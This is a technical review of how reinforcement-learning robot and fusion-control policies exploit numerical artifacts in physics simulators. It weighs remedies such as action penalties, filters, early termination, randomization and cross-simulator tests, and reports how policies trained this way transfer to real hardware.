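| Adjusted | Demonstrated contacts | 16 |
| Adjusted | Hand-designed, based on position | 10 |
| Not adjusted | Demonstrated contacts | 4 |
| Not adjusted | Hand-designed, based on position | 6 |

The full method clearly beat the unconstrained baseline in the last row. The evidence that the contact reward helps is weaker. With adjusted shapes, it raised the number of successes from 10 to 16, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. With unadjusted shapes, it didn't help, presumably because it rewarded the wrong contacts.

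Kim and colleagues attribute the baseline's failures to unrealistic contacts in the simulator. But badly fitting shapes are a modelling error, and no test showed that the baseline's return depended on a numerical artifact. The robot also ran an image-based policy trained to imitate the simulated one, which could itself have caused failures.

The contact reward specifies which parts should touch but not how hard, so a policy could still press them deep into each other. To prevent this, training ends the episode with a fixed penalty when an overlap becomes too deep. Only 78 of the 512 spheres collide in the simulation. For the others, a penalty replaces the collision, so the robot can pass through them but loses some reward. This saves computing time, but it works only if the penalty for passing through an object is always larger than the reward gained by doing so.

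### When a penalty is too weak

Designers often penalize motor energy, squared torque, or the squared change between one action and the next. This discourages the violent or trembling movements that many exploits need. The penalties are usually small. In *ConCent*, the penalty on an action is 0.01 times the sum of its eight squared components. Each component is between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.08 per action.

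Consider a walking robot with 12 joints that earns 1 point per action for walking normally. By trembling at full strength, it can exploit a contact error and earn an extra 0.5 points. Each joint command then changes by 1 from one action to the next, so the squared changes add up to 12. With a penalty weight w, trembling at a fraction s of full strength adds

0.5 · s − 12 · w · s²

to the reward per action, if the extra speed is proportional to s.

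| Penalty weight w | Gain from full trembling | Most profitable strength s | Gain at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −5.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is too weak. At 0.05, full trembling no longer gains points, but the policy can still gain 0.10 points per action by trembling less than half as hard. A designer who checks only full trembling would therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty works. A squared penalty never fully removes this exploit, because it shrinks faster than the gain as the trembling gets weaker. A penalty on the absolute change would remove it completely at any weight above 0.042. Both penalties also discourage the sudden corrections that a robot needs after a stumble.

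A penalty on motor energy makes an exploit more attractive if the physics engine does some of the motors' work. At 1 point per joule, getting 50 joules from the engine reduces the penalty by 50 points, and doubling the rate doubles that reduction. A designer could instead penalize the energy the engine creates, as measured by an energy audit.

### Limiting and filtering actions

A policy can outweigh a penalty with enough reward, but it can't exceed a hard limit. The simplest limits restrict each joint's target angle, its torque, or how far a command can change at once. A low-pass filter limits rapid changes by mixing each new command with the previous filtered one:

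filtered(new) = α · command + (1 − α) · filtered(old)

With α = 0.2, a command that switches between −1 and 1 at every action produces a filtered signal that switches between only −0.11 and 0.11. But the filter also slows the response. After a sudden change in the command, the filtered signal takes five actions to cover 67% of the change, or a tenth of a second at 50 actions per second. The designer also has to limit the size of the commands, or the policy can cancel the filter's effect on trembling by making them nine times larger. The real robot needs the same filter because the policy learned to act through it.

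Limits can also reduce how hard a robot presses objects into each other. In *IndustReal*, the real arm adds each action to its previous target position instead of its current position. This helps the arm overcome friction, but if an object blocks the arm, the target can move far ahead of it. Tang and colleagues therefore describe a version that limits the distance between the target and the arm. Used in training, such a limit would cap the pressing force. With a controller stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a 2 cm limit caps the force at about 20 newtons.

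None of these limits stops an exploit that needs only slow, gentle movements, such as resting a part on a badly simulated edge.

### Ending episodes where the simulator is unreliable

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in simulation to control the 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for fusion research. The simulator was generally accurate, but the researchers knew of regions where it modelled the plasma's behaviour poorly. To keep the policy away from these regions, they ended an episode with a large negative reward when it met specified conditions, a method they call "learned-region avoidance".

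The negative reward matters because ending an episode just before it would finish anyway takes away little reward. The policy could earn at most 100 points per second, and most episodes lasted one second. Without the negative reward, entering a forbidden region 0.05 seconds before the end would lose it at most 5 points. The training software also checked the conditions at all five simulation steps within each action, so the policy couldn't pass through a forbidden region unnoticed between actions.

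The policies then controlled the real plasma without further training. In the first experiment, the plasma current reached 150 kiloamperes, with a typical error of 0.62 kiloamperes, and the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm. Degrave and colleagues did not train a policy without these conditions, so the benefit of avoiding unreliable regions is unknown. Some of the conditions also enforced the machine's operating limits. The simulator deliberately leaves out some plasma physics, so its errors may have been mostly modelling errors, but the method would work the same way for numerical errors.

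The researchers also used learned-region avoidance for a fault in the real machine. Its power supplies could get stuck when a coil's current changed direction, so the researchers discouraged currents near zero in training. The policy learned to raise the voltage so that the current crossed zero without the power supplies getting stuck.

Later fusion work also ends episodes early, though not necessarily because of doubts about the simulator. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) ends an episode when the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target shape, to make training easier. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists ten conditions for ending an episode, besides a time limit, and records which one ended each episode. A designer can use such records to see whether a policy keeps reaching the same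 boundary.

A robot designer could similarly end an episode when two bodies overlap by more than 5 mm. The policy might then learn to stay just below the limit. An engine that clears a 4.9 mm overlap in one 4 ms step still pushes the bodies apart at 1.2 m/s. The designer may therefore also need a penalty that grows with the depth of the overlap.

### Randomizing the artifact

Randomization changes the simulator's settings between episodes, so a policy has to work across all of them. For example, an exploit might add 500 points at a timestep of 4 ms but make the robot stumble and lose 200 points at 2, 3, 5 and 6 ms. The exploit would raise the score if every episode used 4 ms, but would lower it by 60 points on average if each episode used one of the five timesteps at random.

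The method fails if the exploit does no harm at the other settings, because it then still gains 100 points on average. It also fails against an exploit that works at every setting. For example, an exploit that gains 100 points per millisecond of timestep gains 400 on average. Lowering the range to include very short timesteps would reduce this gain but take more computing time.

A policy with memory could infer which timestep is in use and apply the exploit only when it works. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies with memory to push a puck with a robot arm. In each episode they randomized masses, friction and other settings, which the policy could infer from its recent observations and actions. On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of attempts, compared with 67% for one without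 memory. Degrave and colleagues caution that policies with memory might become too specialized to the simulator.

A setting would be harder to infer if it changed at every step. But *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, warns that changing it that often greatly increases the variance in training and usually means rebuilding the simulation each time.

Peng and colleagues also tested which randomized settings mattered. When they kept the time between actions (the control step) fixed in training, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. When they varied it, they added a random delay that averaged 1 to 8 ms to the usual 40 ms. They attribute the benefit to delays in the real controller. The physics timestep was always 2 ms, so this result is not evidence for randomizing it.

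Most randomization concerns physical properties. Bao and colleagues list masses, friction, motor strength, delays and similar quantities, but no numerical settings such as the timestep. *CTBC* (2025), which trains a wheeled two-legged robot to climb obstacles, comes closer because it randomizes friction between 0.2 and 1.6 and bounciness between 0 and 1 partly to compensate for simplified contact physics. *Isaac Lab* also lets designers randomize the contact offset, the distance at which the engine starts to generate contacts. No published experiment seems to randomize only the physics timestep or the number of solver iterations and measure the effect.

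*PolySim* (2025) offers the closest evidence, because it trains a simulated humanoid in several physics simulators at once. The researchers tested all policies in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. On one motion, policies trained with randomized physical parameters in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of tests. Training in both also gave 10%, but adding a third simulator, Genesis, raised success to 100%.

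Combining Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim may not have helped because both use PhysX, so a policy could rely on the same contact errors in each. Another possible explanation is that Genesis resembles MuJoCo more closely. The average tracking error was no better with three simulators than with two (199 against 178), and the test covered only one motion. Training in several simulators took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer per training round than using the slowest one alone, but it required running all of them at the same time.

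Randomization can also create artifacts. Peng and colleagues varied link masses down to a quarter of their normal value and controller gains up to double. With the lightest links and highest gains, a joint's natural frequency is 2.8 times normal, which brings it closer to the limit at which the integrator becomes unstable. The 2021 review advises designers to check that each randomized simulation is numerically stable. Wide ranges can also make a policy overly cautious, according to Bao and colleagues. Tang and colleagues avoided randomizing the dynamics in *IndustReal*, partly because doing so can reduce precision.

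### Does patching just lead to the next exploit?

When a designer removes one exploit, training may settle on the remaining exploit that earns the most reward. The hide-and-seek agents kept finding new exploits this way.

Designers don't have to keep patching exploits forever. Suppose the best policy without an exploit earns 1,000 points, and three exploits earn 1,500, 1,200 and 900. Once the designer removes the first two, the third earns less than the best legitimate policy, although training could still get stuck on it before finding something better. Sims's creatures moved legitimately once he had fixed the errors they exploited. In *IndustReal*, the best policy's success rate changed by less than three percentage points depending on how much overlap Tang and colleagues allowed. The policy had evidently stopped relying on deep overlap, and the results on the real arm suggest that no equally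 serious exploit replaced it.

Unlike Sims's corrections to the physics, a training penalty acts only on what the designer measures, so it can favour exploits that the measurement misses. If the training software checks for overlap at 1,000 points on a peg, a policy might learn to push a thin edge between those points into the solid part of the socket. A final test using the same points would also show no overlap. To catch this, the designer needs a check that was not used in training, such as a denser set of points, a smaller timestep or a second physics engine.

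## What do exploited artifacts mean for transfer to real robots?

A policy that earns part of its return from a numerical artifact should lose that part on a real robot, because the artifact exists only in the simulator. The closest real-robot test involved a flawed collision rule, and its results roughly fit this prediction. No published experiment seems to have tested the prediction for artifacts caused by the timestep, penetration recovery or solver tolerance. Researchers mostly attribute a policy's failure on hardware to friction, deformation, motors or sensing, and rarely check whether a numerical error contributed.

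### How to test the claim

Suppose a walking policy scores 1,200 points in simulation but only 400 once the designer removes a contact artifact. If the rest of the simulation is accurate, the policy should score about 400 on the real robot.

A low return on the robot isn't enough to confirm this, because an exploit can fail there for other reasons. According to Bao and colleagues, a motor's electrical properties filter its torque commands, which delays them and weakens fast peaks. Suppose the filter acts like a first-order lag with a time constant of 10 ms. It barely affects a leg that swings twice a second, but it cuts the torque of a 25 Hz tremble to 54% of the commanded value. A policy that trembles to exploit a contact error would then fail both because the error is missing and because the motors can't deliver enough torque at that frequency.

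A better experiment would train policies with and without the artifact, then test both groups in the simulator with the artifact, in the simulator without it, and on the robot. The policies trained with the artifact should lose more performance than the others when it is removed, and should lose a similar extra amount on the robot. Tang and colleagues' assembly policies worked on a real arm, but the team did not test a comparison policy there.

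### Robots that cut corners by sliding

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, used a design close to this one. They trained nine policies in Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator, to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. They then tested each policy in a real room with obstacles and in a 3D scan of the same room. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

A robot that hits a wall in Habitat slides along it, whereas the real robot stops. The policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through a wall. A robot that slid 6 cm along one side of a corner and 8 cm along the other would travel 14 cm, but Habitat would count only 10 cm.

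The sliding is a modelling error, since a smaller timestep would not remove it. The error in the distance measurement is closer to a numerical artifact, because it comes from using the robot's position only at the start and end of each move.

Three of the policies trained with sliding and perfectly accurate movements. The other six trained without sliding and with random errors in their movements. The table shows the average of the individual policies' scores in each group. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards reaching the goal by a short path.

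| Training | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding (3 policies) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Without sliding (6 policies) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When the simulator no longer allowed sliding, the policies trained with it scored 0.20 lower, compared with 0.13 lower for the others. On the real robot, the policies trained with sliding scored 0.16 lower than in the simulator with sliding, compared with 0.08 lower for the others. They therefore lost about 0.07 more than the others in the simulator and 0.08 more on the robot, as expected if the claim is true.

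These differences are small, and the random movement errors may explain part of them. On average, the three policies trained with sliding scored higher on the robot than the other six, so they had evidently learned both to navigate and to slide. Kadian and colleagues, however, write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world.

Sliding did more damage to comparisons between policies. With sliding allowed, nearly all the policies reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, but it rose to 0.844 when the researchers turned off sliding in the test simulator, without retraining any policy. The simulator then ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from 9.

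Both correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine policies. The rough 95% intervals are −0.55 to 0.75 for the first and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The researchers chose the second setting because it gave the highest correlation of the 22 settings they tried, so 0.844 is probably somewhat too high.

In an older case from artificial evolution, Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, recalls experiments in which the simulator had more random noise than the real robot. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise, so they scored reliably in simulation but failed badly on the robot. The researchers had added this noise on purpose, so it was not a numerical artifact, but the result shows that a controller can come to depend on random jitter that is present in every trial.

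### What researchers blame when transfer fails

In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to rotate a large cardboard box and to handle a bar. They searched in simulation for motions that completed each task, then trained a policy to imitate the successful ones. The search could favour motions that succeed because of a simulator error, even though the method is not reinforcement learning.

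In one task, the robot had to flip the box in less than half a second. The policy succeeded in 93% of 40 simulated episodes and 82% of 40 real attempts. Across all the tasks, the most common failure on the real robot was unexpected slipping, which Dai and colleagues attribute mainly to friction and deformation. The simulator treats the box as rigid, but real cardboard compresses and its edges become rounded, which weakens the grip and changes the direction of the contact forces.

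Training used friction coefficients between 0.8 and 1.2 for the box, and masses of up to 3 kg. At a coefficient of 0.8, two hands that each press with 20 newtons can hold up 32 newtons, which is enough for a 3 kg box. If the real coefficient were 0.5, they could hold up only 20 newtons, and a 3 kg box would slip.

The explanation is plausible, but Dai and colleagues did not test it. The slipping could also result from a numerical error that made the simulated grip too strong, for example because the hands sank into the box. Replaying the simulated motions with lower friction and, separately, with a smaller timestep could help distinguish these causes. If the box slipped with a smaller timestep and unchanged friction, a numerical error would be the more likely cause. The gap between simulation and reality in this task is also uncertain, because a difference of 11 points between two sets of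 40 trials is only about one and a half standard errors.

In *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction* (2026), Chen, Ruan and colleagues measured how far a real arm deviated from its simulated path. They trained policies in Isaac Lab for an arm with a five-fingered hand, then ran them on the real robot without further training. The robot picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts, but cleaned a table with a squeegee in only 16 of 30.

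During cube picking, the real wrist was on average 2.8 cm from its simulated path. The error grew from 1.1 cm as the hand approached the cube to 3.8 cm as it lifted the cube. Because the error grew under load and was mostly in the load-bearing direction, the researchers attribute much of it to the arm giving way slightly. They also cite camera calibration and differences of up to 1 cm in where they placed the cube. Fingertip forces followed similar patterns in simulation and reality, which suggests that the grasp did not depend on a large contact error.

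In the same study, removing touch reduced real cube-picking successes from 28 to 11 in 30 attempts, and removing vision reduced them to 14. A policy that depends this heavily on its sensors can fail because of a sensor error even if the simulated physics is perfect. Peng and colleagues found that timing can matter just as much when they trained with a fixed interval between actions.

None of these studies estimates what share of failures comes from numerical errors. Bao and colleagues don't either, but they note that solver approximations can amplify modelling errors, so the contributions of different causes may not add up. The evidence does show that any one of several other causes can make a policy fail by itself.

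### Why a crude simulator can be enough

Some policies transfer well from simulators that leave out most of the real world. Jakobi argued in 1997 that this is possible because a simulator has to model accurately only what the controller relies on, so the designer should prevent the controller from relying on anything else.

Jakobi divides a simulation into two parts. The base set contains the interactions that the task needs and that the simulator models on purpose, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Everything else is an implementation aspect, which exists in the simulator but has no counterpart in reality. The method then has three steps:

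1. The designer chooses a base set that is sufficient for the task and builds a simulator around it.
2. The simulator varies every implementation aspect so widely from trial to trial that a controller relying on it would often fail.
3. The simulator varies the base set slightly from trial to trial, by about as much as the designer expects the model to be wrong.

The second step separates this method from ordinary randomization, which tries to cover the range of real conditions. The variation in this step doesn't have to be realistic, because its purpose is to make a feature useless. It does have to change between trials, because a controller can learn to depend on noise that is the same in every trial, as in the experiments with extra noise.

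Jakobi tested the method on a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a junction. The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two tables with 152 values in total. It modelled an endless corridor, because the robot's distance sensors reached only about 8 cm and gave the same readings almost everywhere in the maze as they would in such a corridor. It didn't model the junction, but varied the sensor readings there at random from trial to trial. Controllers that scored reliably in this simulation also worked robustly in the real maze. Jakobi reports similar success with a robot that hung from an overhead gantry and used a camera to steer towards a triangle instead of a square.

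In a modern physics engine, the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart would be an implementation aspect. Varying this speed widely between episodes would not be enough, because the method works only if the variations have nothing in common that a controller could use, and the engine would still push the bodies apart in every episode. The designer would also have to include episodes in which the push adds no speed.

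Jakobi also acknowledges that implementation aspects can be hard to spot. A designer who doesn't know about a faulty collision routine won't randomize it. Too much variation can prevent any successful controller from evolving. The experiments used a wheeled robot and a gantry robot, which have no complex contacts to simulate, so the results don't show that the method would work as well for walking or grasping.

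Walking robots provide more recent evidence. Bao and colleagues cite several policies that worked on real robots without any training on hardware, including one for the two-legged robot Cassie. For the four-legged ANYmal, researchers measured the robot's main properties and heavily randomized others, such as friction. Bao and colleagues also warn that policies transferred this way can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

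These successes are compatible with the claim that exploited return disappears on hardware. Jakobi counts a transfer as successful if the real robot reliably does its task, even if it behaves differently in simulation. By that standard, a robot that walks at 1 m/s in simulation and 0.8 m/s in reality is a success, although an artifact may have supplied the missing 0.2 m/s. Researchers are also more likely to publish the policies that worked.

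### Comparing engines with real impacts

A more accurate solver does not necessarily make a simulation more realistic. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three engines with recordings of 550 throws of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the throws.

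| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.35 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.49 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.51 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

Bullet reproduced the cube's motion about as accurately as Drake and more accurately than MuJoCo, even though Drake and MuJoCo solve their contact equations accurately at every step and Bullet may stop at an iteration limit. MuJoCo's equations describe this cube less well. Its simulated contacts lasted too long and had lower peak forces, so the cube lost energy too slowly. No single choice of settings corrected this across all the throws.

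The simulations ran at 1,480 steps per second, or about 0.7 ms per step. Smaller steps did not improve any engine's predictions. At this step size, the remaining errors came from the contact models and their settings rather than from the timestep.

Acosta and colleagues did not test timesteps as long as 5 or 17 ms, so their results do not show that such steps would be harmless. A single cube on a table is also an easy problem for Bullet's solver, which may rarely have reached its iteration limit. A hand touching an object at twenty points would be a harder test.

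People threw the cube, so the throws were not optimized to exploit simulator errors. A simulator can predict typical throws well and still contain a rare error that training would find. The comparison therefore measures how realistic an engine is in ordinary use, but not how easily a policy could exploit it.

A tilt test measured a real friction coefficient of 0.18, but the value that best fit the recorded motion was twice that in Bullet and little more than half that in Drake. The fitted values apparently made up for flaws in each simulator's contact model, so a designer who enters the measured coefficient may get a less realistic simulation than one who fits it to recorded motion.

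A second dataset, from 22 jumps by Cassie, gave a different ranking. Acosta and colleagues simulated the 50 ms around each landing, using the motor torques measured on the robot. MuJoCo's error was about a fifth lower than Drake's. They left out Bullet because it couldn't represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gears. The MuJoCo model included connecting rods in the legs that the Drake model replaced with simpler parts, so the comparison doesn't test contact alone. Still, an engine's accuracy on one system doesn't guarantee its accuracy on another.

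Acosta and colleagues also tried Isaac Gym on the cube data and found its accuracy quite poor, because at the time users could not adjust how soft its contacts were. They note that another team had already transferred a walking policy from Isaac Gym to a real robot. Walking is in one way easier than predicting where a thrown cube will come to rest, because a walking robot, unlike the cube, can correct its balance at the next step.

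### Searching for behaviour that transfers

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed the transferability approach, which doesn't require the designer to find the simulator's errors. An optimizer looks for behaviour that scores well in simulation and for which the simulation matches reality. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret et al., 2013) describes this as making the optimizer aware of the simulation's limits.

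The method learns a transferability function from a few tests on the real robot. The function takes a short description of a behaviour and estimates how closely the simulation matches reality for it. For a walking robot, the description might include how long each foot stays on the ground and how much the body shakes. If a gait with strong shaking did badly on the robot, the function gives a low estimate to similar untested gaits.

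The optimizer then treats simulated performance and estimated transferability as separate goals. Suppose it has found four gaits:

| Gait | Speed in simulation | Estimated transferability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trembling | 0.6 m/s | 0.1 |
| Fast steps | 0.4 m/s | 0.6 |
| Long steps | 0.3 m/s | 0.9 |
| Short steps | 0.2 m/s | 0.8 |

The optimizer discards the short steps because the long steps are better on both counts. The other three gaits remain as possible compromises. The designer can test the fast and long steps on the robot and use the results to improve the function. An optimizer that scored gaits only on simulated speed would have chosen the trembling gait.

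Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the approach to a small humanoid robot, DARwIn-OP, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. They optimized estimated transferability alongside several measures of walking that they tested only in simulation.

The approach handles modelling errors and numerical artifacts in the same way, since both make simulation differ from reality. The designer doesn't have to diagnose them, but also can't tell from a good transfer result which errors the simulator contains. The approach may also reject a gait that works better on the robot than in simulation, because it selects for agreement between the two.

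The learned function can also be wrong. With ten real tests and thousands of simulated gaits, the optimizer may find a gait that the function scores too highly. Further tests on the robot can correct these errors, but each test takes time and wears the hardware. The method is also harder to apply to a large neural network, whose behaviour may not fit into a short description.

### Does a second simulator predict the real robot?

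Many designers run a policy in a second physics engine before they risk it on hardware. To measure how well this sim-to-sim test predicts real performance, researchers would have to run the same policies in the second engine and on a robot, then correlate the results. No published study seems to report such a correlation for policies suspected of exploiting artifacts. The available figures come from comparing a single simulator with reality.

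*X2Real* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success on general manipulation tasks. The correlation fell to 0.74 when the benchmark included three tasks that need precise control, such as sliding a ring onto a rod. The robot could often try again after a mistake in the easier tasks, but a small error was more likely to end the attempt in the precise ones. These figures appear to compare tasks for one policy, so they show which tasks are hard, not which policy is better.

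*DREAM* (2026) tested three policies in a simulated reconstruction of a real scene. On both tasks, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. However, a random ranking of three policies would be correct one time in six. Success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than on the robot, whereas policies that exploited the simulator would be expected to do better in simulation.

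The policy in *X2Real* had not trained on simulated data, so training could not have taught it to exploit the simulator's errors. Kadian and colleagues' policies were trained and tested in the same simulator, and the correlation was only 0.18 with sliding on. A high correlation for policies trained on real data is therefore weak evidence of a high correlation for policies trained in the simulator. This difference is also the main argument for a sim-to-sim test, because a policy that has never trained in the second engine can benefit from that engine's errors only by luck or if the first engine has the same errors.

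The choice of measure also matters. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and doesn't directly show whether the simulator ranks them correctly. An alternative is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate from any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these values.

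Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 90%, 85% and 30% of real attempts. If a second engine swaps only A and B in the ranking, their rank violations are 5, 5 and 0 percentage points, averaging 3.3. If it instead ranks C first, ahead of A and B, because C exploits an artifact that both engines share, the violations are 60, 55 and 60 points, averaging 58. A designer who deploys the top-ranked policy would lose 5 points of real success from the first mistake and 60 from the second.

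A failed sim-to-sim test can be a false alarm. The three engines in the cube experiment needed friction coefficients of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.36 to reproduce the same throws. If a designer copies one coefficient into every engine, a robot with a sound policy may slip in one of them because that engine's effective friction is wrong. Fitting each engine to the same recording of the real robot would make the comparison fairer.

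Passing the test is weak evidence if the engines share an error. Drake and Bullet both made the cube bounce less than it really did, and all three engines simulated some throws poorly, often those in which an edge or corner struck the table. In some of Cassie's landings, both Drake and MuJoCo made the robot twist too sharply. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the real foot resists twisting because it touches the ground over an area, while both engines apply contact forces only at points. A policy that relied on the extra twist could work in both engines but fail on the robot.

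Engines can also share errors because designers give them the same information. If the robot's description file contains the wrong mass for a leg, or leaves out the delay in its motors, every engine that loads the file will simulate the robot incorrectly. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' box would be rigid in any engine that uses the same model of it.
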